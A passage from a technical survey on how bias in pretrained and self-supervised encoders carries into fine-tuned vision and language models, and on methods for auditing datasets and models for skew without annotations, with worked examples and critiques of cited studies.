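for some numbers $a_i$. If $v$ is a feature that none of the target examples contains, so that $v^\top x_i = 0$ for all of them, then $w^\top v = w_{\text{src}}^\top v$. The classifier stays exactly as sensitive to $v$ as it was before. If the target examples do contain the feature and it is useless for the new task, training can reduce its weight.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning in image models

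Salman and colleagues tested whether bias in the representation reaches the final decision by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures. They pretrained a network on the altered set with labels, adapted it to other datasets that contained no squares, and counted how often adding a square turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. When they retrained only the last layer, this happened more often than in networks pretrained on clean pictures. Retraining every layer weakened the effect but did not remove it. Marking a small percentage of pictures was enough to produce the effect, and marking more did not clearly increase it.

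They then scattered squares at random over the target pictures, so the squares predicted nothing. Retraining the whole network on these pictures removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer left some of it.

Ordinary features behaved similarly. In one experiment, the pretraining pictures always showed dogs with people and cats without them. After fine-tuning on pictures with no people in them, the network still responded strongly to people, whether or not the encoder was frozen. In another, a network that had learned to associate men with old age kept that association after the team retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women. The team also found that bias transferred even when they hadn't strengthened it first. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 responded to a yellow circle, which is associated with tennis balls in ImageNet,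 although CIFAR-10 has no tennis ball class.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one network to recognise gender and three control networks to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then fine-tuned every layer on 1,024 CelebA faces to recognise one of 11 new attributes, and measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men. The gender network led to more bias than any of the controls for four attributes, including blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven. Bias was more likely to transfer if the new attribute was correlated with gender and harder to see than gender. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 fine-tuning pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

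Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement with Salman and colleagues to the frozen layers in the earlier study. That explanation fits the experiments with balanced target data, but not the one with dogs and people, where the bias also remained after full retraining. The linear example suggests that this happened because the target pictures in the dogs-and-people experiment contained no people, so nothing in training could correct the link, whereas the CelebA pictures showed both women and men.

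They also fine-tuned two SSL encoders, MoCo and SimCLR. In one test, women made up 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes. MoCo had the highest AUC of the five starting points, 0.88, but also the most bias, with a false positive rate 46 points higher for men. Raising the share of women to 30% in the fine-tuning data alone reduced the gap to 27 points without changing the AUC. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC 0.85. Reweighting the existing pictures helped less, leaving a gap of 17 points at 40%. Much of the original gap may have come from the skewed fine-tuning pictures rather than from MoCo, so the experiment is better evidence about how to reduce bias during fine-tuning than about how much bias SSL encoders pass on.

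Gaps in coverage were also easy to correct. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks on 128 pictures, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, a collection of photographs mostly from richer regions. A network pretrained on ImageNet was then 8.4% accurate on Dollar Street, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse dataset. Increasing Dollar Street's share to 20% raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

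Few studies directly compare SSL with supervised pretraining. Yfantidou and colleagues cite one by Ranjit and colleagues, in which supervised models tended to keep their pretraining biases whatever the target dataset, while for SSL models the fine-tuning objective and data influenced how much bias carried over. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet also pass on some of their reliance on where objects appear in the image.

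### Fine-tuning data in language models

Steed and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model pretrained by masked prediction. They fine-tuned it to recognise occupations from the BiasBios biographies, with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the model linked each occupation with "she" or "he", and each identity term, such as "Muslim", with negative words. Afterwards they compared the classifiers' error rates across the same occupations and terms.

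The measures before and after fine-tuning were correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms, as the hypothesis predicts. But changing the pretrained model barely changed the result. After an algorithm reduced the gender associations in the embeddings, the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he". When the team randomised the model's weights, the pattern of bias across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with the original. The measures before and after fine-tuning were probably correlated because both the pretraining text and the biographies link surgeons with men.

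A regression supported this explanation. A 10% higher share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A change in the pretrained association as large as the algorithm achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

However, when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of women and men in the biographies within each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.94). They suggest that pronoun counts are only a proxy for differences in how people write about women and men, which balancing does not remove. So although the fine-tuning data is the better predictor of bias in the regression, this does not establish which property of the data causes it.

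The clearest sign of transfer came from deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term. In a network without pretraining, the original pattern of bias disappeared (a correlation of 0.09). In pretrained RoBERTa, the pattern remained (0.93), and the model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. As with the dogs and people, the association survived because the later data contained nothing to correct it.

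*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more success with changes made before the final task. It found less bias in the final classifiers when language models were first fine-tuned with an objective that reduces bias, then fine-tuned again in the ordinary way. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their results because the bias-reducing step was itself a round of fine-tuning, which can overwrite what a model learned earlier.

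### Why embedding scores predict some outcomes and not others

Another way to test the hypothesis is to check, across many models, whether those with higher scores on an association test make more biased decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, did this with two kinds of word embedding, word2vec and fastText. They raised or lowered the embeddings' WEAT scores, froze the embeddings, and used them to train systems for hate speech detection and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to). Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias in the systems' decisions for coreference with word2vec. Elsewhere there was usually no correlation, and sometimes a negative one.

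Retraining cannot explain these results because the embeddings stayed frozen, but the choice of test words explains some of them. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words from the tasks' own bias tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the coreference system's F1 score differed by about 0.1 between the two conditions of its bias test.

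Changing the test data can also make a correlation disappear. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in a task when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. The measure explained only 2.5% of the variation when it was calculated on a different dataset. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias on the BiasBios biographies, while another popular measure correlated less strongly. A weak correlation may therefore reflect a poor measure rather than a lack of transfer. The title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) indicates that the problem persists.

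At the other extreme, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, report an average correlation of 0.83 over 114 analyses of models such as CLIP, without retraining. In one test, they measured whether a photograph of a face lay closer to 25 pleasant or 25 unpleasant words, then had the model retrieve the 500 words closest to the photograph and averaged their pleasantness. Both numbers come from the same similarities between the photograph and words, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. The correlation is also calculated across photographs within a group, so it shows that photographs with unpleasant associations retrieve unpleasant words, but not that one group fares worse than another. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial, because its strength differs between groups.

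In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The choice of pretraining dataset predicted the bias scores, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality had effect sizes about 0.61 higher than models trained on a dataset that replaces people's names with "person". The study measured downstream performance as accuracy on 35 general tasks, not as a gap between groups. The strong positive correlations between bias scores and accuracy, from 0.44 to 0.82, came from tests involving flowers and insects or instruments and weapons. For gender, the significant correlations were negative. The study is good evidence that data shapes embeddings, but it does not test whether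 the bias reaches decisions about people.

Using the same measure before and after adaptation avoids some of these problems. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) did this for four large language models adapted with written instructions (prompts), which left their weights unchanged. It measured how much a pronoun's gender changed the model's choice between two occupations. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94. The size of the bias can still change when the correlation is this high. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain prompt, even though the same occupations remained the most biased.

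Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found almost no relationship between the bias of CLIP models and the bias of systems built on them. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy and different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model to caption pictures and answer questions about them. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them. None of the 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the full system was significant, and the strongest was 0.61 ($p$ = 0.06). The average similarity between the ten models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 before the connecting network to 0.994 after it, so fitting them to one language model had removed most of their differences.

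Ramos and colleagues conclude that CLIP's original bias becomes largely irrelevant, which goes further than the evidence supports. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate correlation. A correlation across models also reflects only differences between the models. If all ten linked women with kitchens equally strongly and passed the link on in full, the study would still find no correlation.

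### How label bias returns

An SSL system has no label bias until someone trains part of it on labels. Suppose a website wants to filter abusive posts by two groups of users, A and B. Each group has written 100 posts, ten at each severity level from 1 to 10, so the data are not skewed. A post is truly abusive if its severity is 6 or higher. An encoder trained without labels gives each post two coordinates, its severity $q$ and its author's group $g$, which is −1 for A and +1 for B. But the annotators are harsher on group B and mark its posts as abusive from level 4.

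A linear probe with the score $q+g-4.5$, which flags a post if the score is positive, fits these labels perfectly:

| Severity | Posts per group | Label for A | Label for B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 30 | Acceptable | Acceptable | −4.5 to −2.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 |
| 4–5 | 20 | Acceptable | Abusive | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 6–10 | 50 | Abusive | Abusive | 0.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |

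The probe flags 70 of B's posts and 50 of A's. It wrongly flags 20 of B's 50 acceptable posts, or 40%, and none of A's. The groups are already balanced, so balancing them would not help. Testing the probe on more labels from the same annotators would not reveal these errors, because it would score 100% for both groups.

With correct labels, the score $q-5.5$ classifies every post correctly and ignores the group, so the same encoder can support a fair probe or an unfair one. If the encoder did not represent the group, the probe would have to use one cutoff for everyone. Flagging posts at or above level 4, 5 or 6 would contradict 20 of the 200 labels in each case, so all three cutoffs would fit the labels equally well. The probe would treat both groups alike, but it might wrongly flag acceptable posts from both.

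The toxicity data that Steed and colleagues used could contain the same problem, because human annotators decided which comments were toxic. In the study's regression, identity terms with a larger share of toxic mentions had higher false positive rates. That share could be high because people often used the term in abuse (dataset bias) or because annotators judged harmless mentions too harshly (label bias). Steed and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' prejudices could also distort the study's measure of harm.

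Retraining the encoder lets the labels influence more of the system. In the example, an encoder that barely distinguished the two groups could lower its loss on the harsh labels by learning to separate the groups. Freezing the encoder would prevent that, but would also preserve any skew from pretraining. Engineers who retrain every layer to remove a pretrained bias therefore depend more on the quality of their labels.

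## Auditing a dataset without annotations

Without annotations, engineers cannot find a skew in a dataset by counting how often each group or feature occurs, but they usually know which collection each image came from. *Dataset classification* uses this source as the label. Researchers mix images from several collections, train a network to predict the source of each image, and test it on new images. If the collections were random samples of the same visual world, the network's accuracy would be close to chance. Accuracy well above chance therefore shows that the collections differ systematically.

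Torralba and Efros introduced the test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". A simple classifier trained on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets identified the correct dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. On crops of cars from five datasets, it scored 61%, compared with 20% by chance. It may have relied on differences in the kinds of car images each dataset contained, since the cars it classified most confidently tended to be side views for Caltech-101 and racing cars for ImageNet.

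Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on much larger collections meant for pretraining. YFCC has 100 million Flickr images, CC has 12 million captioned web images, and DataComp has a billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A network trained on a million images from each identified an image's source dataset with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

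For two equally large collections with distributions $P$ and $Q$, the best possible accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance from the previous section. Suppose that women make up 20% of the doctors in one collection and 50% in another, and that the collections are otherwise alike. The best classifier assigns every man to the first and every woman to the second, and is right 65% of the time. If one collection instead had an invisible watermark on every image, a classifier could reach 100%. The accuracy therefore measures how reliably an image gives away its source, which can be very different from how much the difference matters.

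### Memorisation or general patterns

A network can also learn to identify the source of its training images by memorising them. To observe this, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. With 1,000 images per set, it classified every training image correctly but only about 33% of new ones. With 100,000 per set, training failed because there were too many images to memorise.

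The real collections gave the opposite pattern. Accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per collection to 84.7% with a million. Random crops and other alterations, which make memorising harder, also raised accuracy. The network must therefore have learned patterns that many images in a collection share.

An SSL encoder picks up these patterns without seeing the source labels. Liu and He trained a masked autoencoder on the three collections, froze it, and fitted a linear probe that predicted the source with 78.4% accuracy. The same architecture trained on the source labels reached 82.9%. They also trained a contrastive encoder on each of six collections. On every collection, the encoder trained on that collection had the lowest loss, but an encoder trained on an equal mix had the lowest average loss. The differences between collections therefore affect what SSL learns,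 and mixing sources reduces this effect.

### Differences in content and traces of processing

Collections can differ in what their images show or in how the images were photographed, resized or compressed. Liu and He concluded that the second kind of difference was not the main reason their classifier could tell collections apart, because its accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% after they added noise, blurred the images or changed the colours.

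Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these changes leave an important trace of resizing in the images. The collections have different typical resolutions, and shrinking a large image to the network's input size leaves a different pattern in the pixels than enlarging a small one. Saleknia and Sabokrou also point out that a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments, far above the human volunteers, which would be odd if the task required understanding the pictures.

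Three trained classifiers received 1,000 artificial textures that showed no objects. They assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp when the images were 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and 49–57% to CC when the images were 640 × 640, a common size in CC. In another test, shrinking every real image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarging it again lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

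The textures show that the classifiers respond to resolution when an image contains nothing else, but not how much resolution matters in a real photograph. In a further test, Saleknia and Sabokrou subtracted each image from a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged, and classifiers trained on the remainder scored 88% to 89%. This test is less convincing because they treat the remainder as pure resizing artefacts, when subtracting a blurred copy from a photograph also leaves the outlines of its objects.

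In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) replaced each image from the same three collections with a representation that kept only part of its information, then trained a new classifier on these representations.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0 |
| Image compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
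| Map of object types | 69.8 |
| Long caption written by a model | 66.1 |
| Short caption written by a model | 63.8 |
| Average colour | 48.5 |
| Chance | 33.3 |

The captions are the best evidence that content differs, because a sentence cannot contain resizing artefacts, although a captioning model might describe small or blurry images differently. The captions also show that YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has many products and graphics on plain backgrounds. The gap between 66% and 82% does not measure the effect of traces, because captions also leave out much of the content.

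In medical images, traces may account for more. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) trained networks to identify which of four collections a chest X-ray came from. All images of a patient were kept on the same side of the split so that the networks could not rely on recognising patients. The images were cropped to the lungs, and the upper corners, where printed marks usually appear, were blacked out. The best network still achieved an F1 score of 99.3%. The score was 86.6% on maps that showed only the shapes of organs and bones. The drop suggests that part of the signal lies in brightness and texture, which the maps leave out. Even the 86.6% may partly reflect traces, because a neural network drew the maps and its mistakes could differ between collections.

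Auditors can check a dataset for bias by testing whether a network can classify its images from blank background alone. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on a set of face photographs, in which a network given only a 20 × 20 pixel patch of empty background identified the person 87.8% of the time, where chance was 3.6%. If the images have empty areas, auditors can run the same test with the network identifying each image's source instead of the person.

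Text collections also have both kinds of difference. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared C4 and FineWeb, two language-model training sets that both come from Common Crawl. A classifier told them apart with 87.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.4% when line breaks, lists and other formatting were removed, and to 66.0% when a language model instead rewrote the texts with little formatting. Mansour and Heckel now call such differences "fingerprints" because readers might take "bias" to mean social bias.

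Language models reproduce the patterns that distinguish their training datasets. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three language models, each trained on a different collection. A classifier trained only on the original collections assigned 89.2% of the generated text to the correct collection, compared with 89.8% of the original text.

### Clustering instead of classification

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that a supervised classifier will always find some trace to use, however many the auditor removes. They propose measuring differences in content without training on the source labels. They embed each image with DINOv2, compress the embedding to 20 dimensions, and use K-means to divide the images into as many clusters as there are collections. They then match clusters to collections in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

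On YFCC, CC and DataComp, clustering accuracy was 46.95%, while a linear probe trained on the same embeddings reached 66.91%. The clusters had a normalised mutual information with the sources of 6.6, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 100 (identical). The procedure works when categories are distinct, with an accuracy of 81.8% on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10. Saleknia and Sabokrou infer that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content between the datasets.

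K-means can miss a difference between sources because it finds the largest divisions in the embeddings, and that difference need not be one of them. In the example with 20% and 50% women, K-means might separate indoor from outdoor photographs. Its accuracy at identifying the source would then be 50%, and the auditor would miss the skew. A classifier can identify the source 64% to 66% of the time from the captions of Zeng and colleagues, which contain almost nothing but content.

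The same problem affects a test meant to support the method. Saleknia and Sabokrou mixed DataComp images with copies enlarged by a neural network. A linear probe on DINOv2's embeddings separated originals from copies with 76.6% accuracy, while clustering scored 50.0%, which is chance. Clustering did not detect the trace left by the enlargement, but it might also fail to detect an equally large difference in content.

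They also varied the number of clusters from two to ten, expecting the score to rise if the collections differed in finer categories. The score stayed between 6.3 and 9.0, but it divides the shared information by a quantity that grows with the number of clusters. If the clusters are about equally large, the scores correspond to 0.10 bits of information about the source with three clusters and 0.18 bits with ten, out of a possible 1.58. Finer clusters therefore reveal more about the source, though still not much.

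A better way to isolate content would be to keep the classifier and remove the traces from its input, for instance by comparing only images with the same original size and compression. The clustering result still suggests that no collection occupies a region of its own. Among the images the method matched correctly, those from CC mostly showed people and interiors, those from DataComp mostly showed products and graphics, and those from YFCC mostly showed landscapes and streets, which is similar to what Zeng and colleagues found.

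### From a score to named concepts

Neither accuracy nor clustering says which features are skewed. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, describe a tool that lists them. It starts from the embeddings that CLIP gives to each patch of an image and breaks them down with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an embedding $z$ as a combination of a few entries from a long list:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\top z), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}^\top a.$$

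Training minimises $\|z-\hat z\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. (The paper prints the penalty on $z$ instead of $a$, but training cannot change $z$.) The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most entries of $a$ at zero. Each entry then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, which Choi and Lim call a concept, such as sand. A language model names each concept from the images that activate it most, but the later steps do not use the names.

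The next step separates *target* concepts, which make an image recognisable as its class, from *context* concepts, which merely accompany it. ConceptScope hides the part of the image where a concept appears and measures how much the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the class name falls. It also keeps only that part and measures how much similarity remains. Suppose an image of a sea turtle has a similarity of 0.30, which falls to 0.20 without the shell and is 0.27 for the shell alone. The fall is measured as 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and the remainder as 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, so their average is 1.2. If the similarity is 0.29 without the sand and 0.15 for the sand alone, the average for sand is only 0.77. A concept counts as a target if its average over all images of the class is well above that of the other concepts.

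Finally, the tool averages how strongly each context concept is active across the images of a class. It flags a concept as a *bias* concept if its average is more than one standard deviation above the mean of all context concepts for that class.

Choi and Lim report that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle images show a beach and 15% are underwater. Mannequins often appear with necklaces, and bridegrooms with East Asian cultural settings. Classes in the datasets they examined had an average of 2.45 bias concepts. This average does not measure how biased the datasets are, because the threshold is relative and will flag the most prominent context concepts even in a varied class. The rule also does not compare classes, so it could flag a background that is equally common in all of them and therefore does not help predict the class.

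Choi and Lim checked the concepts against six datasets with annotated objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions. The average F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better of two methods based on generated captions. They used annotations to choose the concept that best matched each attribute, so the test shows that the list contains the right concepts, but not that an auditor would find them without annotations. They also checked whether the ten images ranked highest for a known bias showed that bias. All of them did on Waterbirds and CelebA. On a harder dataset, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

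Only ConceptScope's autoencoder and its naming of concepts work without class labels. Sorting the concepts requires a class for every image, so ConceptScope cannot fully audit an unlabelled dataset. But an auditor could compare each concept's average strength across sources instead of classes, and so name the differences that dataset classification detects.

### When the audit depends on a biased encoder

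ConceptScope and the clustering method both inspect data through an encoder that learned from skewed data itself. If the encoder gives two groups the same embeddings, as in the four-group example with waterbirds and landbirds, no analysis of those embeddings can separate them. In symbols, for any encoder $f$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(f(P),f(Q)\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

so a small difference between embeddings does not imply a small difference between collections. Choi and Lim acknowledge that their concepts can contain only what CLIP represents. The F1 score was 0.83 for objects but 0.55 for emotions and 0.57 for textures.

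An audit is more circular when the encoder also helped to select the data. DataComp kept images whose CLIP embeddings matched their captions and that resembled ImageNet, so auditing it with CLIP would apply the same similarity measure that was used to select the images.

Repeating the audit with different encoders helps only if their training data differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou replaced DINOv2 with ConvNeXtV2 and obtained nearly the same clustering accuracy (46.4% with DINOv2 and 47.3% with ConvNeXtV2, for models of similar size). They conclude that the low separability comes from the data. But ConvNeXtV2 was trained on ImageNet, and most of DINOv2's training images either come from ImageNet or resemble it. If both encoders fail to represent a feature because it is rare in ImageNet, their results will agree but both will be wrong. A stronger check would add an encoder trained on uncurated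 images, such as SEER, and one trained on images from the dataset's own domain.

The encoder's pretext task also affects what an audit can detect. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders. Linear probes on some CLIP-type models recognised the level of compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy, while SSL encoders generally revealed the least. Ramos and colleagues suggest that CLIP-type models keep these traces because they are trained without strong augmentations. An auditor might therefore prefer an SSL encoder for examining content and CLIP for finding processing traces.

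Auditors can also test an encoder by adding images of a group they are concerned about and checking whether the audit detects them. This shows whether the encoder can represent the group, but auditors first have to think of the group and find images of it.

### Groups that no collection contains

A better encoder would not reveal a group that is missing altogether, because clustering only groups the images in the dataset. More generally, if a dataset contains doctors from cities but none from villages, no algorithm that receives only the images can tell whether village doctors were left out or do not exist, because both situations could produce exactly the same images.

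Comparing collections can reveal a missing group only if at least one collection contains it. Even then, a classifier trained to tell the collections apart may do barely better than chance. If village doctors make up 1% of one collection and none of another that is otherwise identical, the best classifier is right 50.5% of the time. An auditor would have to look at the few images it classifies most confidently to find the difference.

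Finding an absent group requires information from outside the dataset, such as the larger pool from which the curators selected it. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) compared DataComp's pool before and after a filter that keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs that CLIP scores as the best matches. They inferred groups automatically from the images, captions and web addresses. The filter removed data about LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries at higher rates, and some of the groups it cut most were already rare in the pool.

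*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) calls for curators to document what they leave out. It reports that the C4 dataset has 156 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 198 billion in a version without the blocklist filter. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this filter was more likely to remove mentions of marginalised groups. But even a complete record of the filtering would not show who was missing from the original pool. DataComp's pool includes only web images with a text description, so it excludes people whose photographs never appear online with one.

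For groups outside the pool, auditors need a list of the groups the data should cover, such as census categories or regions of the world. They can then look for those groups by hand in a random sample. If none of 300 randomly chosen images shows a given group, they can be 95% confident that it makes up less than 1% of the dataset, because a group with a 1% share would be missing from such a sample only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This check needs few annotations but covers only the listed groups.

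## Auditing a model without annotations, and separating the sources of bias

A skew in the training data does harm only if a model learns it, so auditors also need to test the trained model. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) points out that most fairness criteria refer to an outcome label, and that researchers have hardly explored how to audit an encoder without such a label. Several methods reduce the need for labels, but each still relies on some human input.

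### Clusters that the encoder handles poorly

An SSL encoder's pretext loss doesn't require labels, so auditors can compare it across different kinds of images. They embed a set of new images, cluster the embeddings, and calculate the average pretext loss in each cluster, or the average distance between the embeddings of two crops of the same image. They then look at the images in the clusters with the highest values to see what they have in common.

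A single loss value per image is too noisy to identify images from rare classes. *Improving Contrastive Learning on Imbalanced Seed Data via Open-World Sampling* (2021) found that the choice of crops could change an image's loss more than the image's difficulty did, so it averages the loss over many random augmentations. *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization* (2022) instead tracks each image's loss over the course of training. *On the Effectiveness of Out-of-Distribution Data in Self-Supervised Long-Tail Learning* (2023) measures how similar each image is to the closest 2% of other images in the batch. If the similarity is low, the image probably belongs to a rare class. All three papers use their scores to improve training on rare classes, but an auditor could use the same scores to find those classes.

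A high loss can have a harmless cause, such as a cluttered picture whose crops show different things. The loss can also be low when the representation is poor. In the four-group example from the theory section, the encoder easily matches two crops of a landbird over water because both show water, even though its embeddings do not capture the bird's species. Clustering the embeddings would not reveal that this information is missing either.

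In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues tested a related clustering method on a real system that used a simple set of rules rather than an SSL encoder. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used this system to score students who received a grant for living away from home on their risk of misusing it. The score depended on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. An earlier audit had found that the system disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background.

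The clustering tool starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which a chosen measure varies most. Here the measure was whether DUO's algorithm had rated a student "high risk". Holstege and colleagues built the clusters from 80% of the data on 214,599 students and tested the differences on the other 20%, correcting for the number of comparisons. Without these precautions, the tool would also report differences that arose by chance, because it searches for them.

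The tool found three clusters, in which the algorithm had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. Students in the 50% cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. Official statistics suggested that 41% of them had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other two clusters. The tool had therefore pointed to the disadvantaged group without using any data on origin.

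The tool clustered students by the same three characteristics that determined the risk score, so the clusters were almost certain to show some difference in risk ratings. Connecting the clusters to migration background was harder and required outside statistics. By the rounded figures, only about 35% of the students with a non-European background were in the cluster, so an auditor who compensated only that cluster would have missed most of them.

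To apply the tool to an SSL encoder, an auditor could replace the risk rating with the averaged pretext loss. Finding the clusters would then require no labels, but a person would still have to work out what the clusters have in common.

### Groups in which a classifier fails

With class labels, auditors can also use a classifier's mistakes to find groups that nobody has named. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues train a classifier, move the training images it gets wrong into a separate "hard" branch of their class, and train it again to predict both class and branch. They can repeat the split several times. On Waterbirds, 82% of the landbirds over water ended up in hard branches, as did 73% of the blond men in CelebA. The method needs no group labels, although the researchers used them to calculate these percentages.

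Suppose that a share $\rho$ of birds appear over their usual background, and that the classifier predicts the species that usually goes with the background with probability $1-\epsilon$. The share of its errors that involve birds over an unusual background is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, these birds make up 5% of the images but 72% of the errors. If the classifier's predictions matched the background only 80% of the time, their share of the errors would fall to 17%. The method therefore works best on classifiers that rely almost entirely on the spurious feature.

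Li, Liu and colleagues use distances between embeddings in *Let Samples Speak* (2025). They calculate the average embedding of each class and look for images that lie closer to the average of another class than to their own. In their simplified model, the relevant feature has the value 1 or −1 and the spurious feature $B$ or −$B$. Images with the unusual combination lie closer to the wrong class if

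$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

$B$ only has to exceed 1.05 if the two features agree in 95% of images, but it has to exceed 2.24 if they agree in 60%. An auditor could therefore miss a weak correlation even when the spurious feature is twice as strong as the relevant one.

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for embedding coordinates that contribute to errors. For each class, it compares a coordinate's median value in misclassified images with its median in correctly classified ones. A higher median in the misclassified images suggests that the coordinate carries a spurious feature. *NeuronTune* then sets such coordinates to zero and retrains the last layer.

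Because these methods depend on class labels, biased labels can mislead them. Suppose annotators have labelled 30% of the female doctors in a dataset "nurse". A classifier that reproduces these labels perfectly makes no errors according to the dataset, so the methods find no group on which it fails. If another classifier correctly identifies these women as doctors, the methods will flag them as a group on which that classifier fails.

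### Changing one attribute of an image

Auditors who already have an attribute in mind can change it in a picture and observe the effect. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) defines a counterfactual image as one that differs from the original only in a sensitive attribute and whatever that attribute causes. It measures fairness by how often a classifier's prediction stays the same between the original and the counterfactual. The researchers changed the apparent sex of faces with an image editor that follows written instructions. Annotators then checked the sex and three other attributes, including blond and grey hair.

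The same pairs could be used to audit an encoder without a classifier. If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$, the auditor would measure

$$m(x,x')=1-\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

Any edit moves the embedding, so the auditor needs a control, such as having the same editor redraw the face without changing its sex. If changing the sex moves the embedding by 0.20 on average and redrawing moves it by 0.05, the encoder probably responds to sex. If redrawing moves it by 0.18, most of the movement comes from the editor.

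The direction in which an edit moves the embedding also matters. When an edit changes $x$ to $x'$, the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ changes by $w^\top(f(x')-f(x))$. If the edit moves the embedding by (0.3, 0), the score changes by 0.3 for a probe with weights (1, 0) but stays the same for a probe with weights (0, 1). A large movement therefore shows that a later classifier could use the attribute, but the classifier may not use it.

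Image editors can introduce biases. According to *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024), the controls that confine an edit to one attribute can leave artefacts that change a model's predictions. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) describes "stereotype replacement", in which an edit also causes an unrequested demographic change. For instance, an edit meant to change a person's sex might also lighten their skin.

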